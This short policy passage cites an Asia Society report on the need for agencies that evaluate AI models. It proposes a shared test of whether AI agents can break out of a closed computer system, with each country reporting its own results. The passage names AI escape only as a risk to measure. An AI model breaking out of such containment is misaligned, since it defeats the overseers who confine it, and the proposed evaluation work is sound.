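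Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless both countries have agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds. A useful first project might be a common test of whether AI agents can break out of a closed computer system. Each country could run the test on its own models without revealing their weights, but would have to trust the other's reported results.
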